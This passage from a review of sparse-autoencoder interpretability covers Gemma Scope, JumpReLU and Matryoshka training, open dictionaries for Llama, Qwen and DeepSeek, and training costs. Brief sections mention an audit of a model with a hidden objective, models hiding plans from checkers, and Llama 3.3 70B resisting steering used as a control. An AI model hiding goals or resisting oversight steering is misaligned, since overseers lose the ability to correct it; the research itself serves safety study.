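The best evidence that simpler methods do as well as dictionaries therefore comes from small models. Anyone who doubted early interpretability results because the models were small has the same reason to doubt this evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that several measures gave substantially different patterns on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and suspected that the smaller model represented the relevant concepts less well. Dictionaries might likewise be more useful on a model as capable as Sonnet.

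But simpler methods can also improve with model size. In the steering tests by Wu and colleagues, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the score for labelled dictionary features stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but larger models tend to follow instructions better, which directly helps prompting.

Anthropic's comparisons on Sonnet gave mixed results, so they don't show that dictionaries gain an advantage in larger models either. So far the laboratories have shown that dictionaries can find interpretable features in large models, but most comparisons with simpler methods have been on small ones. These results have little bearing on attribution graphs, because a linear probe doesn't explain how a model reached its answer.

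### Finding concepts nobody has named

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know which concept they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all concern known concepts, and that dictionaries are more promising for finding unknown ones. They suggest looking for concepts that bias a model's answers without anyone realising, or that predict patients' health.

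Researchers have begun to use dictionaries to generate hypotheses in social science, according to *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025). For example, a researcher might want to know why readers click on some headlines and ignore others. They could find the features that fire more often on the popular ones, read the features' labels, and treat each label as a hypothesis to test on new data. A wrong label matters less here than in a safety monitor, because the later test should expose it.

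The question-mark feature at Google DeepMind is a small discovery of this kind. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw in their data with linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts. They point out that researchers can use a small model's dictionary to inspect data intended for a larger one, because the flaw is in the data. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much that the best public dictionaries are for small models.

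Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries, then looked for a simpler way to make them. In one, a feature that fired mostly on punctuation scored 0.82 on a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. They found that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They later ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. That result would have led them to the same conclusion.

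The other discovery was in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often fired on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the original label 25% of the time. An ordinary probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. The probe and the single feature were about equally accurate overall, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the majority vote differed from the original label. The probe had been trained on labels that included the wrong ones, while the feature was learned without labels.

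Dictionaries still had some advantages. The team found both flaws with a dictionary before working out how to find them with a probe. A dictionary can also separate the difference between two groups into several features, each already labeled, while a probe gives only one direction for the whole difference.

It is harder to show that dictionaries help people discover something about a model rather than just its data. The closest to a controlled test is Anthropic's 2026 audit of the model with a hidden objective, in which a sparse autoencoder trained on general text gave no reliable improvement.

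## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases

Most of the tests that compared dictionaries with simpler methods used Gemma 2 models, because Google DeepMind had published dictionaries for them. For Gemma Scope, released in August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues studied smaller models than Anthropic and OpenAI had, but they published every part because they thought the cost of training a full set of dictionaries was limiting researchers outside industry.

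### Dictionaries for every layer

Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, which have 26 and 42 layers. For the 27B version, which has 46 layers, they covered only the residual stream at three layers. The main release has over 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different numbers of active features.

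Gemma Scope's 400 dictionaries together contain over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features for a single layer. Gemma Scope therefore gives a coarser picture of each layer, but researchers can use it to follow a concept through the whole model.

The team trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens and in total used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. It saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk so that it could train many dictionaries on the same data. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them.

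### The JumpReLU rule

An encoder often gives a feature a small positive value when the concept is absent. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 when its concept is present and up to 1 when it is not (these numbers are invented). ReLU keeps the false values. An encoder can remove them by subtracting 1 from everything, but then the correct value falls to 4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoided this choice by giving each feature its own threshold, $\theta$:

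$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, the false values become 0 and the correct value stays at 5. The training loss penalises the number of active features, written $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$, and not their size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

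This loss is hard to train with because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on any particular activation, so training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Across many activations, though, a slightly higher threshold switches off a few weak features. Switching off each one lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but may increase the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this trade-off from the values close to the threshold.

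Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's at the same average number of active features, and human raters found the two methods' features about equally interpretable. Features that fired on more than 10% of tokens tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,072 features.

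### How well the first dictionaries worked

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much the loss rose on different kinds of text when they replaced activations with reconstructions. It rose least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspected this was because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

Most of the dictionaries were trained on base models, which only predict text, but many researchers want to study chat models. On replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the base model's dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model, though the difference in unexplained variance was larger. The team speculated that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Those new features could still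 matter to someone monitoring a chatbot.

The team also trained transcoders for the 2B model. At the same level of sparsity, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than sparse autoencoders for the MLP outputs did, the reverse of what Dunefsky and colleagues had found on GPT-2 Small. The team suggested that transcoders may scale less well to larger or more modern models, that JumpReLU may help autoencoders more, or that the studies may have differed in training or had mistakes in their code. Whatever the reason, this is an example of what the critics feared, since a result from a very small model failed to hold on a larger one that was still small.

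### A flaw and its repair

Chanin and colleagues, who worked outside Google DeepMind, found absorption in these dictionaries, including the "starts with S" feature that didn't fire on "short". The first-letter features in every Gemma Scope dictionary did worse than linear probes. In dictionaries with few active features, they tended to miss words that began with their letter, while in those with many, they tended to fire on words that didn't. Absorption was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries.

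A possible repair came from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Neel Nanda, who leads the Gemma Scope team, was a co-author. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains one large dictionary whose first features must also work as a smaller dictionary by themselves. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

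$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes ran from 2,048 to 65,536 features.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the activation for "short" is (1, 1), where the first number represents "starts with S" and the second represents the word itself, and each active feature adds 0.1 to the loss. An ordinary dictionary can represent the activation with one absorbing feature that points along (1, 1), for a loss of 0.1, or with two separate features, for a loss of 0.2, so training favors absorption.

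Now suppose the general feature must also work alone as a small dictionary. If it does not fire on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 2, so the total loss is 2.1. If it fires, the small dictionary reconstructs the first number correctly, its error is 1, and the total loss is 1.2. The general feature should therefore keep firing.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, Matryoshka dictionaries had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for otherwise similar dictionaries. They explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run.

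### What Gemma Scope 2 added

Google DeepMind used a version of Matryoshka training for its second suite, released in December 2025. By then, Nanda's team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it hoped other researchers would find the tools useful. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says the suite is, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

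| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers covered | All in the 2B and 9B models, three in the 27B | All in every model |
| Chat versions covered | 9B, at three layers | All five |
| Transcoders | 2B only | Every layer of every model |
| Dictionaries that span layers | None | Crosscoders for every model, cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B |
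| Data stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also called *Gemma Scope 2*, explains the other additions. An MLP block does some of its work by simply rescaling and mixing its inputs, and an ordinary transcoder uses up features on imitating this. A skip transcoder handles that part with a separate matrix:

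$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

The features in $\mathbf{f}$ can then represent the rest of what the block does. The team found that the extra matrix improved reconstruction for a given number of active features, and its release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends always using the matrix.

Two other tools are meant to find features that a model spreads over several layers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from multiple layers at once. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder covers four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each feature is computed from one of these layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones.

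The other tool is the cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These transcoders take a lot of compute to train because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers requires about four times as many parameters. Google DeepMind trained them only for its two smallest models. Tracing a computation in Gemma 3 27B with the published tools therefore requires a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer graphs.

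McDougall and colleagues also finetuned every dictionary on conversations with the corresponding chat model. They penalised features that fire too often, which eliminated those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

There is less evidence of the new dictionaries' quality for the larger models. The team found that wider dictionaries, and those with more active features, reconstructed activations better without becoming much less interpretable, but it published interpretability scores only for the 1B model. Those scores were automated, and networks with random parameters can also do well on them. The team reported no absorption rates for the new suite and listed as an open question whether Matryoshka training helps with feature splitting.

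### What researchers have done with the dictionaries

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of why models invent facts. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso had tested the first Gemma Scope before its release. The team used sparse autoencoders to find directions that show whether a model recognises a person or thing, such as an athlete or a film. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but changing activity along these directions also affected whether the chat model refused to answer.

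Two members of the Gemma Scope team co-authored the study, so it wasn't fully independent. However, Anthropic used different tools four months later and described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The similarity is one of the better reasons to think a finding from smaller open models can carry over to a production model.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to test whether features in Gemma 3 27B respond to the same meaning in different languages. Karne compared the features active at the end of an English sentence and at the end of its Russian paraphrase. On average, 39% of the features active on either sentence were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Gemma therefore seems to represent some meanings independently of language.

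The published labels were less reliable. Karne took features that fired on both the English and the Russian sentences and had labels describing the sentences' content, then tested them on Serbian translations. The features failed to fire on the translations up to four times as often as on a reworded English sentence. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, with an exact conversion between the two, yet the features failed to fire on Cyrillic sentences up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin ones.

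Feature labels do not show this, so an auditor who relied on a feature labelled "deception" might miss deception in a less common language. Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound because the features were chosen for firing on English and Russian.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are affiliated with Anthropic, found a different problem in 13 open transcoders, including those in Gemma Scope 2. Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, responding to nearly the same direction and having nearly the same effect on the model. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model.

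This is awkward because researchers adopted dictionaries to avoid interpreting neurons. The copies may still be easier to interpret than the neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, which matters because neurons tend to respond to unrelated things mainly when they are weakly active. Transcoders also learned some concepts that neurons lacked. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that represent particular two-word phrases, the transcoder feature they selected fired on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did.

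The transcoder features that weren't copies of neurons varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's computation less closely. A researcher who traces a circuit with one of these transcoders should therefore check whether its late-layer features are just neurons, and be more cautious about the rest. The study covered only open transcoders, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku has the same problem.

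### Is 27 billion parameters large enough?

Gemma 3 27B is far larger than the toy models Casper criticised, and it behaves in many of the ways that worry safety researchers. Google DeepMind proposes using the suite to study jailbreaks, refusals, invented facts, flattery and written reasoning that doesn't match what the model computes. Gemma 3 27B can also express distress when a user gives it impossible arithmetic puzzles and keeps rejecting its answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied this behaviour and found features for apology and distress by tracing neurons directly, without a dictionary.

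Google DeepMind also argues that some behaviours appear only at this size. Its example is C2S Scale, a 27B model that helped researchers discover a potential new pathway for cancer therapy. The company acknowledges that it didn't train Gemma Scope 2 on that model, so the example supports studying models of this size but doesn't show that the tools can explain what they do. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of Qwen-3 models, suggests that planning may also depend on size.

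The suite covers five sizes of one model family, so researchers can test how much size matters. Karne found the same broad pattern of shared features in the 1B, 12B and 27B models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that copied neurons became more common as the models grew, partly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same size. A study of only the 1B model would have underestimated how common copied neurons are in the larger models.

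Gemma 3 is less useful for studying misconduct that requires more ability than it has. If a model can't carry out a long task unsupervised, researchers can't use it to learn how a more capable model would behave several hours into one, or whether that model could hide a difficult plan from the people checking its work. They can use Gemma to develop and test tools for detecting such behaviour, but they would still have to try those tools on a model capable of it.

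## Sparse autoencoders trained by independent groups on large open-weight models

Google DeepMind's open dictionaries cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has trained dictionaries on open-weight models with 70 billion, 671 billion and about a trillion parameters, which shows that a group outside the three laboratories can apply the method to models of that size. But Goodfire studied only one layer of each model and published few measurements of how well the dictionaries work. The groups that covered every layer mostly chose much smaller models.

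### Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen

In July 2024, two months after Anthropic's Sonnet study, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3 8B. EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) has 131,072 features per dictionary and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. But the group had trained only the dictionary for layer 24 on the full sample of 8.5 billion tokens of web text. The others were early checkpoints from a run still in progress. A later set for Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, has 262,144 features per dictionary and lets researchers choose, after training, how many are active.

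*Llama Scope* (2024), from the research group OpenMOSS, was more systematic. It has 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four places in each of the model's 32 layers at two sizes, 32,768 and 131,072 features. Together they contain about 21 million features, though many probably overlap. Researchers now use these dictionaries alongside the others, as in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), which also uses Gemma Scope and EleutherAI's dictionaries.

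Goodfire moved to a much larger model in December 2024. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) described a dictionary trained on real conversations between people and chatbots, a kind of text Anthropic had left out when training its dictionaries for Sonnet. At first, people could use the dictionary only through Ember, Goodfire's hosted service. The company released the dictionary itself in January 2025, along with one for Llama 3.1 8B. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the 70B dictionary covers layer 50 and has an average of 121 active features per token.

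Goodfire removed features it considered toxic from the released version, though safety researchers can ask for them. An auditor studying harmful behaviour would need those features. Goodfire also offered the feature labels only through Ember. A February 2026 notice in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* says that its demo interface and API "have been deprecated". Neuronpedia added support for the 70B dictionary, according to its *Fall Update*.

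In 2025 Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that one was trained on a custom set of reasoning problems and the other on a large set of mathematics problems. Few independent researchers can run a model of that size, so the company also published the texts that most activate each feature. It replaced one of the autoencoders after uploading an incorrect version, according to Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*.

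The broadest recent release, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), comes from the models' own developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, and covers every layer of seven Qwen models. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, from another Alibaba group and the Beijing Institute of Technology, trained sparse autoencoders for chat versions of Qwen3 and promised to release them "in the coming months".

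| Release | Largest model | Layers covered in that model | Features per dictionary | Training text | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | One fully trained, others partly | 131,072 | Web text | MIT licence |
| *Llama Scope*, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32,768 or 131,072 | SlimPajama, a public collection | Public download |
| Goodfire, January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | Not given in the announcement | Chatbot conversations | Llama 3.3 licence, toxic features removed |
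| Goodfire, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 | Not given in the announcement | Reasoning and mathematics | Public download |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B | All 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | Alibaba's own pretraining data | Public download |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 8B | First nine, residual stream only | Not given for this model | Educational web text | Promised |

### What it costs to train a dictionary

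A dictionary for activations of $d$ numbers with $F$ features has about $dF$ weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With $T$ training tokens, the cost is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times 2dF \times T = 12\,dFT$$

Doubling the number of features doubles the compute required, and teams usually add features when they move to a wider model. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 features for each of the $d$ numbers in a dense model's activation, so the number of features is $F = 16d$ and compute grows with the square of $d$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used only four features per number and five million training tokens on Llama 3.1 70B.

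| Model | Numbers per activation | Features | Weights in one dictionary | Storage for a billion tokens, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 0.13 billion | 4 TB |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.54 billion | 8 TB |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 0.84 billion | 10 TB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.54 billion | 16 TB |

The last two columns are calculated from the widths, assuming two bytes per number. A set of dictionaries for Qwen3.5 27B, one for each of its 64 layers, has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, notes that the resources these dictionaries require can limit researchers to a subset of layers or models.

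Storing activations is a separate problem. *Llama Scope* puts one activation of Llama 3.1 8B at 8 KB, so one layer's activations for EleutherAI's 8.5 billion tokens would take up about 70 TB. EleutherAI's software avoids this by computing activations during training and discarding them, though each new training run then has to run the language model again. EleutherAI says the software can train dictionaries for half the layers of Llama 3 8B at once on eight GPUs with no more than 48 GB of memory each.

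Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports storing activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The activations covered 3 billion tokens and took up about 33 TB after compression. Goodfire ran the model on existing text because a model can read many tokens at once but generates them one at a time. Ten machines with eight GPUs each collected the activations in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, excluding dictionary training. A less efficient approach would have taken the same machines nearly a week.

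*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that training a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on one layer of Qwen3 1.7B took 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At that rate, all 28 layers would take about 3,250 GPU-hours. But the same team needed 352 GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a slightly narrower model, using the same text, so GPU-hours depend on more than the size of the dictionary.

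Researchers may also need trial runs for each new model. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) used a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ on its first models, but needed 3 for Gemma 4 26B and 300 or 700 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. It attributes this to larger activations, which are about 34 times as large in gpt-oss. In the basic loss, that would multiply the squared error by $34^2$ and the L1 penalty by 34, so a $\lambda$ of 0.34 would keep the same balance, and something else must account for most of the increase for gpt-oss.

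Checking feature descriptions can take more computing time than training the dictionary. *FADE* (2025), a method for evaluating these descriptions, took 72 GPU-hours for 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, at about $36 per 1,000 features. At that rate, a dictionary of 131,072 features would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, 40 times as many as it took to train the dictionary for Qwen3 1.7B. This ratio is rough because the two studies used different models and perhaps different chips. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed cheaper ways to score descriptions and released the software.

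The easiest saving may be in training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trained dictionaries of about 64,000 features on Qwen3 8B with either 5 million or 500 million tokens. The smaller sample gave 98.4% of the loss recovered, compared with 98.9%, and an automated interpretability score of 0.85, compared with 0.87. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the share of the loss left unrecovered was nearly 50% larger with the smaller sample. Goodfire thinks that a model as large as Kimi K2 needs billions of tokens because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions, but it hasn't published a comparison that would test this.

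### What changed at 70 billion parameters and above

The best evidence of a difference between large and small models comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they used dictionary features to push a model off topic, it sometimes interrupted its answer with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B did this 3.8% of the time, more often than smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

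The team also found 26 features connected with this recovery. When it set them to zero, the model's rate of multiple attempts at an answer fell by 25%. Tests with random features and new prompts suggested that the effect was specific to these features. But most of the repeated attempts remained, so the 26 features explain only part of the behaviour. The models also differ in training as well as size.

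This matters for safety because steering is one proposed way to control a model. A model that corrects for hostile steering might also correct for steering meant to make it more honest. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish the two.

Goodfire had noticed something similar in DeepSeek R1. When it steered some features too strongly, R1 returned to its normal behaviour before becoming incoherent. In other models, stronger steering had made the answers more fixated and then incoherent, much as Anthropic found with Sonnet. Goodfire suspected that training R1 to reason had made it better at noticing its own confusion. The results from Llama 3.3 70B slightly weaken that explanation, because that model recovers from steering without being a dedicated reasoning model. However, the corrections it writes in its answers may have a different cause.

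R1 was also hard to steer at the very start of its chain of thought, so Goodfire had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesizes that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. The company said it hadn't systematically investigated either effect. It compared R1 with models that weren't trained to reason, so neither effect can be attributed to size.

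Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its 8B dictionary before release, but only 3.5% from its 70B dictionary. This gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the figures combine harmful features with dead ones and could just as easily reflect better training of the larger dictionary.

### Agreement with the laboratories' results

The outside groups mostly agree with the laboratories on the basic findings. *Llama Scope* found that about 10% of its features couldn't be interpreted. It also found, as Anthropic had on Sonnet, that wider dictionaries contained new features as well as finer versions of old ones. *Qwen-Scope* used OpenAI's extra loss term for dead features, with the same weight of 1/32, and almost all its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead features.

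According to Neuronpedia, Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen reproduced the GPT-4o persona result on Qwen and Llama models. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, a peer-reviewed study, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study reasoning in the DeepSeek-R1 series. Goodfire also looked for reasoning features in that series, but described its work in blog posts.

Goodfire's experiments on Llama 3.3 70B support Anthropic's finding that steering can damage a model's accuracy. McGrath and colleagues asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, it spoke like a pirate and got most facts right, but not the galaxy's size. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and some quantities were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, yet the Claude model that rated the answers gave a high score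 because nobody had asked it to check facts. Goodfire's later announcement also used a Claude model to rate steering for coherence and relevance, so those ratings may not reflect factual errors either.

Some researchers train dictionaries but steer models by other means. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on 500 million tokens, using one GPU for each 8B-class model. It found directions without the dictionaries, used the dictionaries only to interpret those directions, and did all its steering with the original directions. This fits the earlier benchmark results, in which simpler directions steered better than dictionary features.

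Google DeepMind found that dictionaries for Gemma 2's residual stream raised the model's loss more than dictionaries for its attention outputs did, but He and colleagues found that residual stream dictionaries preserved the model's performance better on Qwen3 1.7B. He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs are more closely tied to context, so errors in them do more harm, but that would not explain the Gemma result. Both groups used the JumpReLU design, but they used different training data and He and colleagues studied a chat model, so any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

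Unusually large activations make such comparisons harder. Because training minimises squared error, an activation 100 times the normal size can contribute 10,000 times as much to the loss. A dictionary can therefore score well by reconstructing a few extreme tokens. The Qwen team left out the largest activations, which were especially common on the first token of a text in two of its models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary dictionaries with ones that bypass the direction in which activations vary most, across eight models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Groups that treat these activations differently can report different shares of variance explained even if their features are equally good.

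### Open and closed dictionaries compared

The largest closed dictionaries have far more features for a single layer than the open ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet has 128 times as many as EleutherAI's largest, or about 46 times as many if only Anthropic's live features count. The open dictionaries are therefore likely to miss many more rare concepts, judging by the laboratories' own findings. But they cover more layers, so a researcher can follow a concept through all 64 layers of Qwen3.5 27B. Anthropic described dictionaries for just one layer of Sonnet, and OpenAI for just one layer of GPT-4. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku spans every layer, but outsiders can't download it.

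The quality of these dictionaries is harder to compare. The dictionary trained on 500 million tokens of Qwen3 8B activations recovered 98.9% of the loss and OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2%, but these figures don't show which is better, because Qwen3 8B is a much smaller model and loss recovered is a lenient measure. In its Llama 3.3 70B announcement, Goodfire says it evaluated reconstruction but gives no result. Its posts on R1 and Kimi K2 show selected features and steering examples but no measure of reconstruction, so they give little evidence about how much of those models the dictionaries capture.

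Goodfire has a commercial reason to present these projects favourably. It offered its dictionaries through Ember and named Rakuten and Apollo Research among the organisations using the service. In April 2025 it announced $50 million in new funding. It calls its dictionaries "state-of-the-art", but the announcements don't compare them with anyone else's. The post about Kimi K2 ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. A June 2026 copy of the company's public model list doesn't include the Kimi K2 dictionary. Still, McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that the 70B dictionary captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and doubted that scale alone would fix this.

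Alibaba has a similar interest in showing that its models are easy to inspect and improve. *Qwen-Scope* presents its features as tools for developers. In one example, the model mixed Chinese into an English answer, and turning down a Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese text. The team also used features during finetuning to discourage this mixing, and steered models into repeating themselves to create examples of what to avoid. Casper's standard would also require a comparison with other methods. Because the Qwen team released the models and the dictionaries, other researchers can make that comparison.

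They can't yet do the same for the largest open models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek R1, the largest model for which Goodfire has released a dictionary, is about a quarter of that size.

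## What outsiders can check about results on closed models

Researchers who doubt a result about Gemma or Qwen can download the model and its dictionaries and rerun the experiment. They can't do this with Claude or GPT-4, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters secret. They have to judge results on these models from what the companies publish and from experiments on other models.

### Four levels of checking

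The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how much the possible checks differ:

- Reading the evidence shown. Readers can judge whether the excerpts and steering examples in the paper support the label, but they can't tell what the researchers left out.
- Browsing unselected evidence. Readers can search the paper's linked random samples for text that doesn't fit the label, though they still depend on Anthropic's record of when the feature fired.
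- Repeating the method on another model. Outsiders can train a dictionary on an open model and look for similar features. This tests whether the method works in other people's hands.
- Repeating the result on the same model. Outsiders would have to run Sonnet themselves, force the feature to a high value and read the output. Only Anthropic can do this.

If a repeat on another model fails, the original result may still be right, because the two models may differ. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a certain mechanism. If Haiku does have it, researchers have a 20% chance of finding it in a small open model as well. If the Haiku result is a mistake, the chance is 5%. (All these numbers are invented.) After a failed search, the reader should still be 88% sure:

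$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.80}{0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.88$$

Now suppose researchers could repeat the experiment on Haiku itself, with a 90% chance of success if the mechanism is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A failure would lower the reader's confidence from 90% to 50%.

### What the laboratories made available

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
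| Model weights | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Dictionary or transcoder | Withheld | Withheld, but public for GPT-2 small | Withheld | Public |
| Training code | Method described | Public | Method described, with tracing code for open models | Method described |
| Feature browser | Yes | Yes | Yes, with interactive graphs | Yes, on Neuronpedia |
| Model size | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | 2B, 9B and 27B |
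| Plot units | Missing from some plots | Loss expressed as a share of GPT-4's training compute | Feature changes expressed as a share of normal activation | Anyone can remeasure |
| Peer review | None at publication | Oral presentation at ICLR 2025 | None at publication | Workshop paper |

Templeton and colleagues wrote that Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They therefore didn't report the model's size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They didn't say which reason applied to each choice.

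Sonnet's undisclosed size matters most for the charge that the field studies only small models. Anthropic's main claim was that dictionary learning works on a large model, but readers can't compare Sonnet's size with that of Gemma 2 27B or Llama 3.3 70B. They also can't use the result to estimate how features, or the compute needed for dictionary learning, change with model size.

The other two omissions do less harm. If a plot of loss against compute has no units, readers can see the trend but can't calculate how much compute a bigger dictionary would need. With a simplified tokenizer, they can't be certain which piece of a word activated a feature.

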